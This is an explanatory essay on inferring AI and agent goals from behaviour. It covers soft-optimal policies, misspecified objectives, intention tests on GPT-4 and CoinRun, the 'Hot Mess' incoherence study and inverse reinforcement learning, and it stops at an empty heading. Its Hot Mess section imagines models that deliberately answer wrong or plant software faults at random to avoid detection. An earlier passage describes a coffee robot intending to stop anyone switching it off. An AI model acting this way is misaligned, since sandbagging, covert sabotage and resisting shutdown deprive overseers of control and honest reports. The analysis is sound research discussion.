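In other positions only one move makes sense, so almost anyone can predict it. During the 2006 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik's opponents suggested that his moves matched a computer's suspiciously often. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan checked the second game, and reports in the slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that Kramnik had agreed with the engine Fritz 9 on 29 of the last 32 moves. But 21 of the 32 were completely forced and 5 were ties between several moves. The other six were four significant matches and two clear mistakes, which Regan considered indistinguishable from chance. A high rate of successful predictions therefore means little until we know how many real choices the player had.

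Dennett accepts in *True Believers* that a politician's speech, like the stockbroker's trades, is predictable only in outline. We can't predict the exact words, but we may be very confident that the politician will side with the unions against their own party. Dennett sees this as a strength, because a prediction that doesn't depend on the details can support further predictions. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend him, that a news conference would follow, and that people would write letters to newspapers about the editorials. Nobody could derive this sequence from physics or biology in practice. But each step also relies on knowing how governments and newspapers work, which we couldn't learn from a list of the President's desires.

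### Beliefs, competence and ties

Besides assumptions about the system's beliefs and competence, an observer who wants a probability for each action needs a rule for ties.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, show how to attribute beliefs and a goal to a machine together. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker.) The observer supplies a goal, a model of the hidden world, and a rule that translates each internal state of the machine into beliefs about that world. The interpretation is acceptable if the beliefs change with each input exactly as probability theory requires and every action is optimal given those beliefs. The model need not match the machine's real surroundings, so actions that are optimal under the model may work badly in practice.

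This definition does not allow for careless mistakes. If a mouse that can see the cheese heads towards it only eight times in ten, the observer must find beliefs or a goal that would make each wrong turn optimal, or give up the interpretation. Observers who want to allow for mistakes usually borrow one of two rules from reinforcement learning, where designers use them to make a learning system try actions it does not yet rate highly.

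The simpler rule is *epsilon-greedy*. In the version that David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook gives in *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, the agent takes a random action a fraction ε of the time. Otherwise it takes the best one. With n actions, one of them best, and a random choice that covers all n, the probabilities are

P(best action) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(each other action) = ε/n

If a mouse has two possible actions, ε = 0.4 means it takes the best one with probability 0.8. If several actions tie for best, the observer has to specify how the mouse chooses among them.

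The other rule is the *soft-optimal* or Boltzmann policy, which makes better actions more likely without always choosing the best:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

Here Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s, and the rationality parameter β sets how sharply the system prefers better actions. With only two actions, the formula reduces to

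P(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where d is the difference between their expected utilities. For the mouse, which gets +1 with the cheese and −1 without it, d is 2.

| β | Towards the cheese | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows its policy approaches the optimal one. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that β = log 2, or about 0.69, fits the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. They use the best-fitting value of β in their measure of how goal-directed a policy is.

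The value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the utilities. If we score the cheese +10 and its absence 0, d becomes 10, and the same mouse has a β of about 0.14. Rewriting the scores is different from making the cheese matter more to the mouse. If the stakes double while β stays at 0.69, d rises from 2 to 4. The soft-optimal rule then predicts that the mouse will go the right way 94% of the time instead of 80%, while the epsilon-greedy rule predicts no change. An observer could test these predictions with a bigger piece of cheese.

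Poole and Mackworth's *12 Learning to Act* criticises epsilon-greedy for treating all actions except the best alike. Suppose the friend driving to the airport can take routes of 30, 31 or 90 minutes, and each minute costs one unit of utility. With ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy gives these routes probabilities of 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3%. With β = 0.5, the soft-optimal rule gives 62% and 38% to the two quick routes and less than one in a trillion to the slow one. The first rule may describe a driver who occasionally daydreams, and the second a driver who is bad at judging small differences. Both drivers want to get to the airport quickly, but the first is far more likely to take the 90-minute route, which could make a passenger miss a plane.

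The soft-optimal rule also breaks ties, by giving equally good actions equal probabilities. This assumption can be wrong, since a driver with two 30-minute routes may always take the familiar one. The predicted probabilities also depend on how the observer lists the options. If one of the two routes is listed twice, once for each lane, its probability rises from a half to two thirds.

### What the objective leaves out

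Some objectives omit features that people care about. If an omitted feature has no effect on how well the system can do, its possible values tie. For example, a video recommender that maximises viewing time could have a blue or a grey background if people would watch for just as long with either. But if the feature uses up something that would serve the objective, the best policy will push the feature to an extreme.

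*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by capping the sum of the four values' squares at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality.

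If no number can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, it shifts resources to the two things in its objective, keeping the numbers within each pair equal.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

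At first the designers benefit, because revenue and engagement are so low. Past the midpoint they lose more than they gain, and they end up worse off than when they started, even though the system's score rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum if the process settles. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the objective, so the process would not yet have settled. An observer could therefore predict that diversity, which the objective omits, would fall to zero, but only by knowing the resource limit as well as the objective.

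A second theorem applies when no gain possible within the resource limit could make up for an unlimited loss in any one attribute. In that case, optimisation will end with utility below any given level, however low, if a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

Both theorems concern objectives that omit something completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that an objective could instead take account of every attribute but in too simple a way. The paper studies objectives that contain errors, and one example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. The system assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but values the crash at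 1.

The probability of a crash depends on how strongly the system optimises. Cross and colleagues use a formula much like the soft-optimal one, but apply it to states of the world instead of actions. They multiply each state's initial probability by exp(k × its value to the system), where k is the strength of optimisation, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the four states start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. An observer who knew the system's values exactly would still need to know k to say whether a crash was likely.

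Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong value is enough to make such a disaster possible in any finite world where people consider no state perfect. It does not make disaster inevitable. If the system had valued the crash correctly and only made the mistake of valuing turning the second train at 0.6 instead of 0.7, strong optimisation would still have sent both trains straight on.

Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard a system optimises, and give Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* as an example. It picks at random from the fraction of available actions that it scores highest. This helps only a little at the small junction, where the top half of the four settings consists of the crash and the best setting, so the quantilizer would choose the crash half the time. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings. If the system wrongly ranked one disastrous setting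 first, a quantilizer choosing from the top tenth would pick it about once in a hundred times, whereas a perfect optimiser would pick it every time.

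## How a policy produces an outcome

An observer who knows how a system will probably act at each step still has to work out where those steps lead. The outcome formula gives the probability of an end state by adding up the probabilities of all the paths to it. Two systems that look equally reliable at each step can have very different chances of reaching their goals, depending on whether they respond to their mistakes.

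### Ten moves, or as many as it takes

Suppose two robots each have to reach a charger ten cells along a corridor. Each time a robot tries to move towards the charger, it ends up one cell closer with probability 0.8 and one cell further away with probability 0.2. The first robot tries ten times and then stops, wherever it is. The second checks its position after every try and keeps going until it arrives.

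The first robot succeeds only if all ten moves go the right way, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Each slip adds two cells to its final distance from the charger, because it moves one cell away instead of one cell closer. It will most likely slip twice and stop four cells from the charger.

The second robot advances 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 cells per move on average, so it needs an average of 10 / 0.6, or about 17, moves. With unlimited time and a corridor that extends back as far as the robot might slip, it is certain to arrive.

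| Moves allowed | Chance that the second robot has arrived |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 1 |

An observer can therefore be sure where the second robot will end up, but will mispredict one in five of its moves. Its whole route is even harder to predict, because the robot takes the most likely route, ten moves straight to the charger, only 11% of the time. The first robot has the same goal and success rate, so the observer can predict each of its moves equally well, but can predict its final position only poorly.

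The second robot's certainty of reaching the charger also depends on the corridor. If a slicker floor cuts the chance of a correct move to 0.55, the robot still always arrives, but needs 100 moves on average. At 0.4, it drifts backwards and has less than a 2% chance of ever arriving. Persistence also can't help the robot if it falls into a stairwell it can't climb out of. At the original success rate, it falls in on about one in a thousand trips if the stairwell is five cells behind the start, and on a quarter of trips if the stairwell is one cell behind.

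### Houses, billiard balls and square roots

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes this kind of convergence without assuming that anything has a goal. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target configuration set*, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it is the builders, the materials and the site together. If someone knocks down a few walls, the builders rebuild them, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint.

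If we move one billiard ball by a few inches while the others are rolling, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite pushed off course does not return to its old orbit, though we can use physics to calculate exactly where it will go. To predict where the balls or the satellite will end up, we need to know about every push. With the builders, by contrast, we can ignore most disturbances. In such cases, a goal predicts the end state better than it predicts any single step.

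The target set may have many members. Flint points out that cutting branches off a growing tree will change its final shape, but not its tendency to reach full size. Someone who knows this tendency can predict the tree's size but not where each branch will be.

A basin of attraction is easy to overestimate. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. Flint writes that the program will recover if we overwrite the guess with any number. But the program measures the error by squaring the guess and comparing the result with two, so −1.414 gives the same error as 1.414. If we replace the guess with −1, the program will settle on the negative root, and if we replace it with exactly 0, the program will stop there because the slope it follows is flat. An observer who had tried only positive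 numbers would have no evidence of either result.

Adding an intelligent agent to a system usually widens the basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the target outcome. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it, and a robot built to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds new weaknesses. Flint notes that reversing a single sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, whereas no such small change would make an ordinary ball roll uphill.

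*Defining optimization* raises a problem for definitions of this kind, which is that any process can trivially be described as aiming at whatever state it ends in. Flint's definition addresses this by requiring that the process would still reach that state from a different start or after a disturbance. The billiard balls don't meet this requirement, because their final arrangement would change. The ball in the valley does, since it would still roll to the bottom, though few people would say that it wants to get there. Convergence makes an end state predictable whether or not the system has anything like a desire for it.

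### Two drivers on a narrow road

When the outcome depends on several agents, we may not be able to predict it even if we know what all of them want. Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road, and each can keep to their own left or their own right. If they choose the same side, they pass each other and score 1 each. Otherwise they block each other and score 0. Their objectives don't conflict, but we can't tell from those objectives which side either driver will choose.

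Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no one would do better by changing only their own. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. Neither driver can do better by changing policy alone, because the other is equally likely to be on either side, and they block each other half the time. The same two objectives can therefore lead to the drivers passing on the left, passing on the right or getting stuck.

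Making one side better for everyone does not guarantee that drivers will use it. Suppose the right-hand verge is muddy, so that passing on the left is worth 2 to each driver and passing on the right is still worth 1. Both keeping right remains an equilibrium, since a driver who switched alone would go from 1 to 0. In the random equilibrium, each driver now keeps left only one time in three, because that probability makes the other driver's two options equally good. They therefore pass on the better side only one time in nine.

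To predict what will happen when two drivers approach each other, an observer needs to know what each expects the other to do. Drivers in Britain and France are equally keen to avoid a collision, but drivers in Britain expect oncoming cars to keep left, while those in France expect them to keep right.

Sometimes even knowing everyone's policy doesn't help much to predict the outcome. *The Power of Noise* gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who has started to lose and can stop the losses by choosing at random. If both players do this, an observer who knows exactly what they want and how they choose can still say only that a win, a loss and a draw are equally likely.

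### The garage and the car

Even a reliable forecast of the outcome doesn't show which parts of it the system was trying to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. He was as sure of destroying the car as of getting the money, but he started the fire only for the money.

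Ward and colleagues turn this into a test. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4. Burning the garage gives him 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

| What we guarantee | Value of burning | Value of not burning | Intended? |
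|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 6 | 0 | No |

The full definition compares the policy an agent followed with one it could have followed instead. It fixes a set of outcomes at the values the actual policy would have produced, and checks whether the alternative would then have given at least as much expected utility. No smaller set may pass the same check. This requirement matters when someone has several reasons. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition counts all three as intended, but not the newsletter she also receives, because the set passes the check without it.

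An agent also intends the means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off first, because it could skip either step if the result were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the agent's decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects the agent's utility. The car fails the second requirement. The definition uses the agent's own beliefs about these causal links, which may be wrong.

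An observer can use the distinction to predict what will change if circumstances do. Bob will still start the fire if Alice moves her car. But if the insurer pays him even without a fire, he won't start one, and the car will survive.

Knowing the outcome an agent intends may not be enough to predict how the agent will get it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that wants a user to keep watching. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches this preference or is addictive. A policy of matching the preference and a policy of showing addictive videos therefore work equally well for the recommender. It intends the same outcome under both, though the user may care a great deal which one it follows.

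An observer who can't see an agent's beliefs or utilities can arrange for the outcome it is suspected of pursuing to happen anyway, and watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Evidently, it had not been running right just to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect it.

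Ward and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-4 by adding a sentence to its prompt. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get the user to seek help. In a less convincing case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and supplied new information.

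The test is exact only if the agent would adapt optimally to every such change and would change its policy only when it gains by doing so. The observer and the agent must also share a correct picture of what causes what. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

### The "Hot Mess" experiments

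When a system produces an outcome its designers did not want, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal or no consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) drew this contrast in a blog post and proposed that more intelligent agents, including humans, tend to be "a hot mess", meaning that they behave less coherently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure the difference by giving a model the same task many times. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from their average. With suitable definitions of distance,

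error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its errors are all inconsistent.

The arithmetic is easiest with the Brier score, one of three versions the researchers tried. For a multiple-choice question, it represents an answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each other option, and adds up the squared differences. The table shows four imaginary models answering a question whose correct answer is A.

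| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The best model has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes the make-up of the errors and not how common they are.

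Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, which were current in the summer of 2025. They gave the models science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would act in safety-relevant situations, such as someone planning to disconnect it. In most settings they collected at least 30 answers to each question. They graded the code by which automated tests it passed.

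The clearest result is that, on every type of task, errors were less consistent on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. Instructing models to think for longer, however, improved accuracy and, except with Sonnet 4, made errors slightly more consistent.

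Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group of MMLU questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed the same or became less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then ran each one for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably. The networks made no random choices, so the variance came entirely from the different starting points, whereas a perfect imitator would have reached the bottom from all of them.

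Hägele and colleagues suggest that, unless something corrects them, small deviations build up over a long sequence, as they do for the robot that stops after ten moves. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. But an agent usually can't average over several attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues take the results as some evidence that future AI systems may fail mostly through accidents like those in factories, and less often by steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained them for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They add that an AI could still coherently pursue a goal that its developers chose badly and trained it for.

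### Does variance rule out a goal?

The paper drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that "incoherence" had a narrow technical meaning in the experiments and a much broader one in the conclusions. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would score as highly incoherent, even though it rarely made errors. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The team later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper and softened the blog post.

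The two sides still disagreed about model size. RobertM argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that inconsistency clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those two used the small networks trained to walk downhill, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The evidence on size remains mixed for real language models.

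The result about length is stronger, but its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models, which would weaken any claim about how models work inside. It would not help an observer predict which mistake a model will make after long reasoning.

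Inconsistent errors do not by themselves show that a system has no goal. Suppose a mouse starts equally far from two pieces of cheese and goes to each half the time. If an observer assumes that it is after the upper piece, it fails on half its trips, and error-incoherence is 0.5. If the observer assumes that it is after any cheese, the same behavior includes no failures. A commenter on RobertM's post made a similar point about games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which the best players deliberately vary their moves.

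Hägele and colleagues recognise that bias is meaningful only relative to a target, and they mostly chose tasks with clear targets. Their software tests, for instance, treat two different programs as equal if both work, so many harmless differences don't count as variance. But a clear target does not show what other goal a model might have. A model whose goal was to get a four-option multiple-choice question wrong could choose at random among three equally good answers. A model whose goal was to plant faults in software without getting caught might do so in one randomly chosen attempt out of ten. If each fault made the same test fail, the model's error-incoherence on that test would be 0.9.

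RobertM complained that the paper largely ignored such deceptive systems. The researcher replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. This is right if the experiment measures the outcome the system is pursuing. The saboteur consistently gets a fault into the software eventually, but an experiment that grades each attempt separately would record mostly variance.

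Bias doesn't prove that a system has the wrong goal either. The robot that stops after ten moves is trying to reach the right cell, but on average it finishes four cells short. Bias accounts for 16 of its mean squared error of 22.4, and variance for the other 6.4. RobertM raised this problem about the small networks in the downhill experiment, whose bias came from a lack of ability, not a different aim.

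Inconsistent errors can still be evidence against some hypotheses. Another commenter argued that a highly capable system with one wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, and would have no reason to vary its behaviour unless varying it worked at least as well. If we suspect a model of pursuing a goal with one clearly best action, but it takes that action only occasionally, we should become less confident that it has that goal. The argument is much weaker if many actions serve the goal equally well, or if being predictable would get the system caught.

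Changing the task might separate these cases, though repeating it would not. If we remove the upper piece of cheese and let the mouse see that it is gone, a mouse that was after any cheese will go to the lower piece every time, while one that was choosing corners at random will still go to the empty corner on half its trips.

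## Why one policy fits many objectives

The mouse that sought any cheese and the mouse that chose corners at random behaved identically until someone removed a piece of cheese. Anyone who infers objectives from behaviour can run into this problem, and more data of the same kind does not solve it. Even if an observer knew a system's entire policy, many objectives would fit it.

Indifference is one objective that fits any policy. Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that if a system gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no series of experiments can rule out indifference, because an indifferent mouse could happen to behave in every new maze just as a mouse that wants cheese would. They therefore require a method to find the right reward only for agents that are not indifferent.

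Ng and Russell also described all the other rewards that fit a policy. In every state, the system's action must be worth at least as much as each alternative, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. Many different rewards usually satisfy all the inequalities. If a mouse always takes cheese when it could have a grape, the only condition is that cheese is worth at least as much to it as a grape. Rewards of 10 for cheese and 0 for a grape satisfy that condition, and so do 10 and 9.99.

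### A mouse that gets nothing for the cheese

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a mouse starts at the left end of a row of three squares, with cheese at the right end. At each step it can stay or move one square, and the trial ends when it reaches the cheese. It gets a reward of 8 for stepping onto the cheese and 0 for every other step. Its discount factor, γ, is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value.

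Doubling every reward only changes the units. *Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, changes the rewards much more. It gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, which is 0 if the trial ends there, and sets

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be 8 in the middle square and 0 in the other two.

| Step | Original reward | Doubled | Shaped |
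|---|---|---|---|
| Left to middle | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle to cheese | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Middle back to left | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The shaped reward gives the mouse nothing for reaching the cheese. It rewards the mouse for reaching the middle and penalizes it for then staying there or turning back. But the policies have exactly the same values as before.

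| Policy | Original value | Doubled | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the cheese | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Wait one step, then go | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Go to the middle and stay there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values match because entering the middle square adds 4 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 8, which is 4 when discounted to the time of entry. If the starting square also had a potential, every policy's value would shift by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same.

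Adding the same number to every step's reward can change which policy is best. Amin and Singh prove that it doesn't in environments that run forever, but this trial ends at the cheese. With 10 added to each step, going straight to the cheese is worth 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 19, while never moving is worth 20.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. To illustrate the last of these, say a lever releases a food pellet half the time. One mouse gets a reward of 2 for a pellet and 0 for none, and another gets 0 for a pellet and 2 for none. A pull is worth an average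 of 1 to both, so we can't tell the mice apart by their behavior until someone fixes the lever to release a pellet every time.

Even a repair that raises the success rate from 50% to 51% could matter. If the rewards are 1,001 and −999, a pull at 50% is still worth 1, whichever outcome earns the larger reward. At 51%, it is worth 21 to a mouse that gets the larger reward for a pellet, and −19 to one that gets it for no pellet. Skalse and Abate prove that for this reason no amount of data from one environment can guarantee a correct reward for an environment that works even slightly differently. Their result depends on allowing rewards that, like these, vary with what happens after an action.

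### Moving the walls

Because of the same sensitivity, an experimenter can learn more by changing the environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or also a little about a square y on some of those shortest paths. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that it values y too. In a third maze, it settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives an idea of how much it values each.

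An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to measure how much an agent values each square of a maze. To find the agent's favourite square, the experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the number of candidates each time. The same method finds its least favourite. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between its favourite and least favourite squares. The odds at which it switches give the square's value on a scale from 0 to 1. A single environment can offer such a choice in every square at once, so measuring the values in a maze of 100 squares to within 0.01 would take only about 20 environments.

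Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best of many attempts misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible reduced the largest error to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

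These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every maze and that its reward depends only on the square it reaches. The experimenter must also know how the agent discounts the future.

### What mistakes reveal

Real agents make mistakes, but an observer who knows what kind of mistakes to expect can learn from them. A driver who always takes the fastest route to the airport reveals nothing about whether the next route is nearly as good or far worse. A soft-optimal driver takes the next route more often if it is nearly as good. For any two actions, the soft-optimal rule implies

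log(P(better action) / P(worse action)) = β × d

where d is again the difference in their expected utilities. If we know β, we can work out d from how often the driver takes each route. If we don't, we know only their product.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a soft-optimal policy with a known β determines how the agent's reward ranks all policies, while an optimal policy usually does not. They find something similar when people judge which of two behaviours is better. If a judge errs more often on close calls, the choices reveal how far apart the options are, but a perfect judge's choices reveal only their order. Both findings assume unlimited data and a formula that describes the errors exactly. Even then, the reward itself remains ambiguous. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement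 learning* (2021) shows that an observer can assign any values to the states and still find a reward that produces both those values and the observed policy.

People's errors do not follow the formula exactly, so Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong an observer's assumptions can be before the inference fails. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption is too much. If the observer assumes the soft-optimal rule and only wants to learn which policies would be optimal, it is enough that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To recover the whole ranking, the observer needs the agent to follow the rule, but can be wrong about β by any amount.

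Being wrong about the discount factor is more serious. Suppose a woman values a bicycle at 10 and a holiday at 15, and values anything half as much if it is a year away. She will choose a bicycle now over a holiday next year, because 10 is more than 7.5. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5 will conclude that the holiday is worth at most 11.1 to her. If the observer settles on a value of 9, they will wrongly predict that she would still choose the bicycle if she could have the holiday now. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to arbitrarily small errors about the discount factor or the way the environment works. These worst-case results show that the inference fails for some rewards, but not that it fails for most.

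### Rational, anti-rational or neither

All these methods assume a rule that connects the agent's reward to its actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without such a rule. They describe an agent as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. Their observer knows the complete policy and has to split it into a reward and a planner.

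Any reward will fit any policy, given the right planner. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese, for example, fits each of these descriptions:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for a step towards the cheese, 0 for any other |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for a step towards the cheese, 0 for any other |
| Fixed rule: steps towards the cheese whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

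Watching the mouse in new mazes can't show which of these descriptions is right, because they all predict the same behavior in every maze. Someone who only wants to predict that behavior can therefore use any of them. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help the mouse, who would bring it cheese if they accepted the rational description and keep cheese away from it if they accepted the anti-rational one. The choice also matters for predicting what the mouse would do if it became better at getting what it wants.

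An obvious response is to choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Take the program for any planner and reward that fit the policy, including a pair that we would find sensible. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can be at most slightly longer. A few more symbols turn the policy into "follow this rule and want nothing". Therefore

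complexity of the fixed-rule description ≤ complexity of any description that fits + a small constant

A similar argument applies to the other two rows of the table. Reversing both parts of a sensible description also requires little more than two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

How much this proves depends on the size of the constant. Under the usual conversion of simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a description's probability, so if the minus signs added ten bits, the reversed description would be about a thousand times less likely. But the number of added bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no agreed way to decide which languages are reasonable.

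They also conjecture that a sensible description of a person is much more complex than the fixed-rule one, in which case simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible description would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also have to define what counts as rational, which differs between cultures and on which individuals change their minds. The policy doesn't settle these questions, so answering them makes the description longer.

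Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what someone else wants. Another approach is to learn the planner from data, separately from the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties.

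Looking inside the agent may also help us identify its objective. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a short program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low. We would still have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning.

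### Two sets of beliefs for one robot

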